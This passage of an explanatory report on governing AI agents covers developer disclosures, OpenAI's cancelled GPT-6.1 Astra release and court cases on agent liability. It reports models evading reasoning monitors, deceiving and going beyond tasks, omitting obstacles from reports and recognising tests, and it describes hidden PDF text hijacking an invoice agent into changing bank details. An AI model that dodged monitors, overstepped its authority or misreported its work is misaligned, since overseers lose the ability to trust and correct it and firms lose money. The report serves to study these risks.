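Insurers could also press firms to improve their controls, for example by charging more if several agents share a login or refusing to cover losses when the firm has no log. This would reduce losses only if insurers knew which controls work, which is hard to learn without records of past failures. It is easier to check that a firm holds a certificate than that it stops bad payments, so insurers may give more weight to certificates than to how well a firm prevents losses.

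A regulator can mention a standard in its rules, treat compliance with it as one way to meet a duty, or ask about it during an inspection. This would make a general duty, such as keeping customers' money safe, more specific. The regulator also needs to revise its requirements when the standard changes. Otherwise, firms required to use a particular token format in 2026 might have to keep using it after engineers had found a serious flaw in it.

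A standard can also become evidence of reasonable care when someone is harmed. IDMWORKS, an identity systems consultancy, describes a pattern in which litigants cite a voluntary practice as the standard of care and it becomes an obligation within a few years. That timetable is a prediction, and the consultancy has an interest in persuading firms to start early. Courts decide for themselves how much weight a standard deserves, but a firm that let its agent use the finance director's password would have to justify that choice if a widely used standard had warned against it.

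Records can help either side in such a dispute. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions want logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. If the manager approved £500 for couriers and the agent spent £3,000, the firm could use the log to claim against the product maker. But the log would help the product maker if the manager had approved unlimited payments.

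### Privacy, large firms and competing protocols

An agent's identifier can reveal a lot about the person behind it. If a customer's shopping agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a bank, those businesses could link the purchases. A firm can reduce this risk by using different identifiers with different outsiders and by limiting who can read the details, as with any log of an agent's work. The bank, for example, may need to know that an accountable person authorised a payment, but not who that person is.

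*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace an unknown agent to its owner without requiring every agent to register or constantly reveal its identity. An authority places a distinctive phrase or idea, called a canary, in material that the agent will read. The company that supplies the agent can then search its records for the canary and find the owner. In tests with real agents, simple phrases gave near-perfect detection when nobody was trying to hide. A canary based on meaning also survived paraphrasing, and an attacker who tried to filter it out made the agent worse at its task.

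The method moves some of the privacy problem to the supplier, which must keep searchable records. It also helps little when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because there may be no supplier with a log. Even so, tracing an agent after suspected harm seems less intrusive than making every agent identify its owner on every website.

Large companies influence these standards. The contributors to the Coalition for Secure AI's paper include staff of IBM, Intel, Google, Amazon, Meta and Cisco. The paper advises firms to extend their existing identity systems to agents rather than use separate ones. This is good security advice, since a second system adds another set of permissions that staff can forget about, but it also favours companies that already sell identity systems. Large companies can also send engineers to standards meetings for years, which a small accounting software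 company may not have the staff to do.

Registries raise the same concern more sharply, because whoever runs one can delay or exclude a competitor. They do give stronger guarantees to a bank that accepts only registered agents. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an alternative in which an agent presents signed, short-lived credentials with each request, and the recipient decides whom to trust. It recommends giving unknown agents limited access, such as read-only. This makes entry easier for newcomers, although a cautious bank could still turn them all away.

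Competing protocols are less worrying when they do different jobs or when firms are still finding out which works best. They become a safety problem when software loses part of a permission while translating it from one protocol to another, as when the customs company's system dropped the £500 limit. Standards bodies could reduce this risk by agreeing on a small set of details that every system must preserve, including the person, the agent, the permitted action, the limit and the expiry time. A system that cannot read one of these details should refuse the request.

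Within a single organisation, the benefits of giving each agent a separate identity, narrow permissions and a protected log clearly outweigh the drawbacks. These measures reveal little to outsiders, and the firm can use existing standards. The case for a universal agent identifier is much weaker. It would create a new way to track people before anyone had shown that it would still work after several hand-offs, and a criminal could still steal a registered agent's credentials or operate without any.

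## What developers have adopted

Governments and standards bodies can recommend controls, but the developer decides which ones come with an agent. OpenAI published an early list in December 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes seven practices, each with questions that would have to be answered before it could become a standard.

| Practice | What it involves | A question left open |
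|---|---|---|
| Check that the agent suits the task | Test it in conditions close to real use | How much testing is enough? |
| Limit its actions and require approval | Block some actions and have a person authorise others | How can reviewers avoid rubber-stamping? |
| Set cautious defaults | Prefer the least disruptive action, and ask when the user's aim is unclear | What if two defaults conflict? |
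| Make its activity legible | Show the user its actions and reasoning | Does the stated reasoning match what produced the action? |
| Monitor it automatically | Have a second AI system review the first | Can the monitor catch a more capable agent? |
| Make it attributable | Link each agent to an accountable person | How can others verify the link? |
| Keep it interruptible | Let the user shut down the agent and any agents it has started | Who is responsible if nobody can stop it? |

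Shavit and colleagues imagine that a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the product maker could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Since each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for any uncompensated direct harm. They make no strong recommendation about who that should be.

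Some of the practices are harder to carry out than they sound. An agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to do it instead. If the same model does the work and checks it, the running cost may double, and hidden text that hijacks the agent could hijack the monitor too. If someone switches off the invoice agent after it sends a payment but before it marks the invoice as paid, it may pay again when it restarts. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback for such interruptions.

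They also warned that the seven practices would not be enough, and did not cover how to protect agents from attackers.

### What developers disclose about 30 agents

Two years later, some of these practices were common and others rare. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 agents by 31 December 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside itself and adapt to new tasks. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, for example by attracting 10,000 web searches or being worth $1 billion. The agent had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming.

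These criteria exclude the invoice agent, which does only one job, and agents that a developer runs only internally, like those in the Hugging Face incident.

Seven of the researchers recorded 45 items about each agent, including its price and emergency stop, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

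| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reference to a company safety framework | 15 |
| Published scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| A documented sandbox or other isolation | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

A system card is a developer's report on a system's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although one passage in the paper gives the number as two. Other developers often relied on a card for the underlying model, which is a poor substitute because it cannot cover the tools, memory and permissions that somebody else adds later.

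Developers disclosed the least about agents for business workflows, where Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat products. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had already found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety.

A developer that discloses no test results may still have run the tests. The Index uses "none found" when its researchers found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something was absent. A developer that sells to businesses may also show its results to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

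If a developer publishes no safety test results, that is only weak evidence that it ran no tests, because nobody knows what share of the developers that test publish their results. Suppose half of all developers run serious safety tests, and 30% of those publish the results. Out of 100 developers, 85 would publish nothing, and 35 of those would have tested. The chance that a developer with no published results had tested would be 41%, only a little below the 50% a buyer would have assumed anyway. If 90% of those that tested published their results, the chance would fall to 9%. Without published results, buyers also can't check a supplier's assurances from public documents.

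Disclosures can also contain too little detail to be useful. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, reports that an outside company tried to break into its product, but does not say how the company tried or what it found.

### What the four largest developers promise

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported on safety more thoroughly than most developers. The table's entries on products other than OpenAI's newest models come mostly from the Index, so they describe those products as of the end of 2025.

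| Developer | Permissions and approval | Tests and documents for agents | Company framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive steps such as checkout; agents built with AgentKit can run without a person | Cards for ChatGPT Agent and Codex; tests in 2026 of whether models obey restrictions | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | Claude's chat product waits for the user after each set of actions; Claude Code users can turn on automatic approval | Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items | Responsible Scaling Policy |
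| Google | Gemini's chat product also waits; Gemini Enterprise agents can run without a person | Card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Microsoft | Payables Agent needs approval to post entries; Copilot Studio agents can run without a person | No card for a specific agent | Responsible AI Standard |

Human supervision of agents varies between products from the same company. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each sell one product that waits for human input and another that an incoming email can start with nobody watching. ChatGPT Agent includes approval steps, for example, but a firm that wants them in OpenAI's AgentKit has to set them up itself.

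The company frameworks mostly address a different problem, dangerous abilities in the models themselves. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine companies, including all four in the table, set thresholds for these abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Such thresholds would not require a product maker to add a daily cap on payments.

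Parts of these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says it also uses the document to explain how its practices fit with California's law.

OpenAI has published the most recent evidence about whether a large developer follows its own policies, and it is mixed. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) and all evaluations that give tools to its more capable models. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it also began monitoring all customer use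 of that model with tools.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the overview also reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Astra could therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitors missed some misbehaviour, although OpenAI saw evasion mainly when testers asked for it.

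Outside checks are less common. At the end of 2025, the Index found third-party testing for only three agents, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data. These checks concern models and the companies' research, and do not establish whether a particular customer's agent asks for approval when it should.

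### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision, it confirmed that it had cancelled the release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

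The two faults are worse together. An invoice agent that splits a £7,000 bill to avoid the checkpoint exceeds its authority, but an honest report would let the firm find out the same day. If the agent instead reported a single approved payment, the firm might not notice until an auditor compared the report with the bank statement.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a voluntary standard can stop a release. The company gave up a launch that was only weeks away after researchers objected. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Customers for agents want to buy that ability.

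The cancellation is weaker evidence that such standards will hold under heavy commercial pressure. OpenAI still had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two cheaper models a week before the cancellation. It had also spent the summer explaining the Hugging Face incident, and another agent that exceeded its authority would have been unusually damaging. A company with no other product and little public attention would face a harder choice.

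OpenAI's directors also have obligations that most companies' directors lack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that under the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure, directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety decisions. Nothing public shows whether that duty influenced the cancellation, but if it did, it would be a mistake to expect the same from a developer without one.

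Cancelling a release also does not determine what happens to the model inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether or not a model reaches users, and OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. The July incident illustrates why safety during internal use matters as much as safety at public launch.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

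Omitting obstacles sounds much like the second fault for which OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Perhaps the new model's omissions were milder, or OpenAI was willing to accept a small decline in one area if the others held up. Commercial pressure might also have led it to lower its standard. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify what score would have passed. They could if OpenAI published each test's pass mark in advance, along with the scores of any model that failed.

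Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The first half of this argument is persuasive, since good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart. But having weaker evidence that the model behaves equally well in ordinary use does not show that it behaves worse.

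The delay doesn't seem to have left OpenAI far behind. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new Astra costs 20% less per token (the unit of text by which developers charge) than GPT-6 Astra. On a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI reported a score 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. Having a better model seven weeks away may have made it easier for OpenAI to cancel the earlier one.

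### Why developers add controls, and why they don't

Large customers give developers a reason to add controls. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that large enterprises already favour suppliers that can show disciplined testing and safeguards. The Index is consistent with this, but also suggests that developers supply what purchasing departments ask for. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as a security certificate, while ten had no documented safety framework.

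Developers also adopt shared protocols when these make a product more useful. Twenty of the 30 agents supported MCP, which connects agents to tools and so lets them do more for their users. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that a site could confirm where they came from. Both protocols are open to everyone, but signing mostly benefits the websites an agent visits.

Reputation is also an incentive, but it can discourage openness, because a developer that reports a failure may look less safe than one that says nothing. That risk is smaller when competitors report failures too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under test gained access to real organisations. Liability could be a stronger incentive if courts make developers pay for harm that a reasonable control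 would have prevented.

The most obvious argument against controls is their cost. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running a model. If the same overhead applied to an invoice agent that costs 10p per invoice to run, monitoring would add 2p, and would be worthwhile if it prevented one wrong payment of £1,840 in every 92,000 invoices. However, the product maker would pay for the monitoring, while the savings would go to the firm using the agent. Unless the firm can see the difference and will pay for it, the product maker saves money by leaving the monitor out.

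Controls also delay research. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The company said the cost and delays to its research were great.

Competition makes both problems worse. Shavit and colleagues describe a software company that believes a rival is using agents to write code without human review. It drops its own reviews to keep up, and soon both companies have insecure code, though each would have preferred to go more slowly. The researchers also expected product makers to cut monitoring to undercut each other on price.

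Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, overall risk must not increase as a result. The clause is understandable, because a careful company can't protect anyone if it loses all its customers. But it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, and OpenAI would judge whether the condition was met. By September 2026, OpenAI was arguing that confidence in safety must increasingly determine the pace of progress.

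Developers sometimes maintain safeguards even when they compete. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reserve their most capable hacking tools for approved users. They have strong reasons to do this, because a customer who used such a tool for a major attack would embarrass its developer and invite regulation. A missing payment cap in an accounting product is unlikely to have either effect, so developers have less reason to add one.

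### What is left to the deployer

If a developer does little, most of the seven practices become the deployer's job. This is often the case with products for building business agents. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of 13 such products let customers set up safeguards but documented no isolation. HubSpot's product requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. HubSpot cannot foresee everything customers will do with the product, and they have no way to inspect the model.

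The firm with the invoice agent can supply several controls itself:

| If the product lacks | The firm can |
|---|---|
| A spending limit | Set one at the bank |
| A stop button | Cancel the agent's access to the bank and mailbox |
| A usable log | Keep the bank's record and a copy of every invoice |
| Honest reports | Compare the agent's summary with those records each day |

OpenAI's findings about its newest models make the last of these more important. Suppose the agent reports that it has paid 37 invoices and omits three that it could not match to a supplier. Every statement in the report is true, but three suppliers have not been paid. Staff who only read the summary would probably miss the omission, but they would catch it if they counted the 40 invoices that arrived.

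The deployer cannot take over all of the developer's work. If an agent ignored a limit once in every 10,000 tasks, a deployer that tested it on 500 past invoices would have about a 5% chance of seeing the fault. A developer that ran 54,000 realistic tasks would have a better than 99% chance, if its monitors recognised the fault. The deployer would also have to repeat its tests whenever the developer changed the model.

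A small firm should ask the product maker for test results on the whole agent, including how often it exceeded its permissions and how often its reports were wrong. If the maker has no such results, the firm can still use the agent to draft payments and have a person send them.

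## How courts assign responsibility for what an agent does

Suppose the invoice agent receives an email that seems to come from the cleaning company, with a £4,800 bill and new bank details. White text in the PDF adds that the firm has already verified the change. The agent updates the supplier record and pays. By the time the real cleaning company asks for its money, the fraudster has moved the £4,800 abroad.

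The fraudster owes the firm that money, but the firm will probably never identify them, so a court must decide which of the honest parties bears the loss. It cannot order the agent to pay, because the agent isn't a legal person and owns nothing. A claim against anyone else can take five main routes. The table follows rules that English and US law broadly share, except for product liability, where it follows the EU's new directive.

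| Route | Who could be liable | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The firm, to the cleaning company | That the bill is due and unpaid |
| Contract | The product maker, to the firm | A promise, such as to check changed bank details, and a loss caused by breaking it |
| Negligence | The product maker or model developer, to the firm | A duty to protect the firm from this kind of loss, and carelessness that caused it |
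| Product liability | The product maker or model developer, but only to individuals | A defect that caused injury or certain other damage |
| Agency | The firm, for what others do on its behalf | That the firm gave authority, or appeared to |
| Unauthorised access | The fraudster | Deliberate entry into a computer system without permission |

Few judgments deal with AI agents, so lawyers argue by analogy from cases about other software. Of the four most discussed cases, only Amazon v Perplexity concerns a system that pursues a goal over several steps.

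### Contracts that no person read

The cleaning company has the easiest claim. The firm owes it £4,800, and the deception of the firm's software doesn't excuse the firm any more than the deception of a clerk would. The result might change if the fraudster had broken into the cleaning company's mailbox, since some US courts ask which side could more easily have prevented the fraud.

The firm's claim against the product maker depends on what the maker promised. Software contracts often limit damages to a year's fees, so a firm that pays £100 a month might recover only £1,200 of its £4,800 loss. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but they are often reluctant when both sides are businesses. The model developer usually has a contract with the product maker but not with the firm.

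A claim against the bank would also be weak. In Philipp v Barclays (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. The court kept an exception for cases where the bank has reason to suspect that someone acting for the customer, such as a dishonest director, is defrauding the customer. It is unclear whether that exception could cover hijacked software.

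Software can also commit a firm to a bargain that nobody at the firm has seen. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrency automatically on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and most orders disappeared. With the market almost empty, B2C2's program used its fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's platform automatically bought ether at roughly that price for two customers who had traded with borrowed funds, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

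Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a mistake. That defence generally requires the other side to have known about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through. The majority therefore examined what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when writing the program. The programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2, not to exploit someone else's error, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for breaking them. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

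The ruling is final, but its reasoning fits AI agents badly. B2C2's program always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so it made sense to ask what its programmer had in mind. If the invoice agent accepted a quote at 250 times the usual price, a court would find no programmer who had thought about that price. The court could still answer Mance's question, so his is the better test for agents.

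### Carelessness and false statements

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care and broke it, and that this caused the loss. Moffatt v Air Canada (2024) applied a version of this rule to false statements. While booking a flight after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy, given on a page linked in the answer, didn't allow claims after travel.

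Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt, the customer, received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

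The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no other court. The chatbot only returned text, and Moffatt decided what to do with it. But the reasoning applies easily to an agent that sends messages. If the invoice agent wrongly told the cleaning company that its money was on the way, and the company therefore turned down a loan, the firm probably could not escape responsibility by blaming the software.

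The £4,800 is harder to recover through negligence. Courts are usually reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss unless the parties had a contract or a similarly close relationship, and this protects the model developer in particular. If the firm overcomes that reluctance, it has a decent argument that the product maker was careless, because hidden instructions are a well-known attack and a careful maker wouldn't let a PDF change a supplier's bank details unchecked. A widely used technical standard or the agent's log could help the firm prove this. If the firm had switched off a check that the product offered, a court could reduce its damages.

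Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law covers the model developer, the product maker and the firm using the system.

AB 316 creates no new duty, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. For example, a product maker could not argue that the agent decided to pay, but it could argue that it warned the firm to confirm new accounts by telephone and the firm didn't. Moffatt suggests that a court would probably have rejected the first argument anyway, so the law's main use may be to save claimants the cost of fighting it.

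### When the software counts as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the company that trained the model.

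Under the directive, a court can also order the maker to disclose relevant documents, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions. It also generally remains responsible for defects introduced after the sale by updates it controls, which suits agents whose models change every few months.

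None of this would help the firm recover its £4,800, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover money sent to the wrong account. It covers death, injury, damage to property that wasn't used only for work, and the loss of data that wasn't used for work at all. It would help a homeowner whose agent turned off the heating in January and caused the pipes to burst, or deleted ten years of family photographs.

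A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have covered more. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Businesses that lose money because of an agent therefore still depend mostly on their contracts and each country's negligence rules.

### The vendor as its customer's agent

Agency law applies when one party acts for another. If a firm's buyer orders supplies, the order binds the firm. Even an order the buyer had no permission to make can bind the firm if the firm led the supplier to believe the buyer had permission. Software can't be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. But a firm that gives its AI agent an email address and lets it order supplies may be bound in much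 the same way, because the supplier relies on what the firm has done.

A software company is a legal person, so it can be its customer's agent. The plaintiff in *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley, is Black, is over forty and has a disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them, with rejections often coming within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Federal laws against discrimination in hiring cover an employer's "agent", and Mobley argued that Workday was one.

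In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin partly agreed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that the software put some groups at a disadvantage. According to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. The other claims survived because Workday's software allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that Lin contrasted the software with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants, since the spreadsheet's seller takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

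Control is the hardest element to prove. A legal agent must be subject to its principal's control, but an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. An employer can switch off features, audit results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This reply is sound but incomplete. Most software customers can do most of those things, so it would make agents of a great many software companies. The useful limit is Lin's, which depends on how much the software contributes to the decision.

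Workday has also challenged the legal basis of the age claims, arguing that they rest on a federal agency's reading of the law and that courts no longer have to defer to such readings after the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in Loper Bright. Chang expects such a challenge to fail against the theory that Workday is an agent, because that theory rests on the wording of the statutes and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".

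In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday had by then disclosed processing about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss recent additions to the case, including claims under California law and a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a sign of disability (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

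The "agent" in the case is the company, regardless of what its software can do. The firm that paid the fraudster can therefore make only limited use of the case, because no comparable statute makes a bill-payment company liable as its customer's agent. If the product maker runs the invoice agent and chooses which bills to pay, the firm could still argue under ordinary agency law that the maker has become its legal agent and owes it care and loyalty. The contract will probably disclaim this relationship, but Chang notes that a contract's label doesn't settle the question.

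### Kolt on hidden information, discretion and loyalty

Noam Kolt, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, uses agency law differently in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Kolt argues that people who delegate work to AI face problems that lawyers and economists have long studied when people delegate to each other. This argument doesn't require software to be a legal agent.

An agent usually has information that its principal lacks. The firm sees that the invoice agent paid 37 bills, but not that two of the matches were close guesses. The agent also has discretion, because nobody can write instructions for every case. An instruction to pay suppliers on time doesn't cover a bill that looks slightly wrong and falls due today. And the agent may serve someone else's interests. If the product maker also sold short-term loans, it could build an agent that paid bills early and left the firm needing to borrow.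 A human bookkeeper who took a commission from a lender would breach a duty of loyalty.

Principals manage human agents through incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt doubts that these will work as well on AI. A commission doesn't motivate the invoice agent, and neither does the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Its decisions may be too fast, too numerous and too hard to interpret for anyone to supervise in the usual way. Kolt therefore wants rules and technical systems that make agents visible, assign liability for the harm they do, and take account of people other than the principal.

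The comparison with human agents also fails on the question of what an agent knows. Courts often treat a human agent's knowledge as the principal's, so a firm can't escape liability by keeping its directors ignorant. It isn't obvious what the invoice agent "knew" about the fraudulent account, since the warning signs may have been in its input without affecting its output. A thousand copies of an AI agent can also share the same fault, whereas a bad bookkeeper works for one or two firms at a time.

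AI agents are in some ways easier to govern than people. A firm can run the same agent on 500 test invoices, record every tool call and block payments in software, which no employer can do with a bookkeeper. Kolt's three problems are a good guide to what can go wrong, but the remedies will have to come more from engineering and the liability of the companies involved than from duties placed on the agent.

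### Who enters a website when an agent does

In Amazon v Perplexity, a US appeals court had to decide who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow this, and on 19 August 2025 it put up a technical barrier. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the barrier. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would let Amazon recognise and block it.

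Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping agent in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that the federal act required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information by doing so, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney relied on Facebook v Power Ventures, an earlier case in which a company had kept using Facebook with its users' permission but against Facebook's wishes.

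The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded from this that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

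The court could have ruled differently. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report reposted on Stockopedia. The court distinguished Power Ventures partly because the judges in that case had focused on permission and assumed that the company itself gained access.

In a narrow decision, the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort, and noted that Amazon could still set terms for its own users. Ropes & Gray warns developers that courts might treat an agent differently if it contacts a website directly from the developer's servers. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting alongside McCarthy, asks how the ruling affects users, since a site that can't sue the developer may try to sue its own customers.

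Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The appeals court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The evening before it filed the complaint, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, for breaching its terms of use.

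Amazon may well do better with a contract claim than with one under the hacking law. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ v LinkedIn, in which hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, won on the hacking law in 2022. Later that year a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

If the agent is a tool, the fraudster may be responsible for the firm's £4,800 loss. Anyone may email the firm an invoice, but someone who hides text in it to make the firm's software change a bank record seems to be using the firm's tool without permission. This argument is plausible, but a court might treat the case as ordinary fraud, and the argument is of little use unless somebody finds the fraudster.

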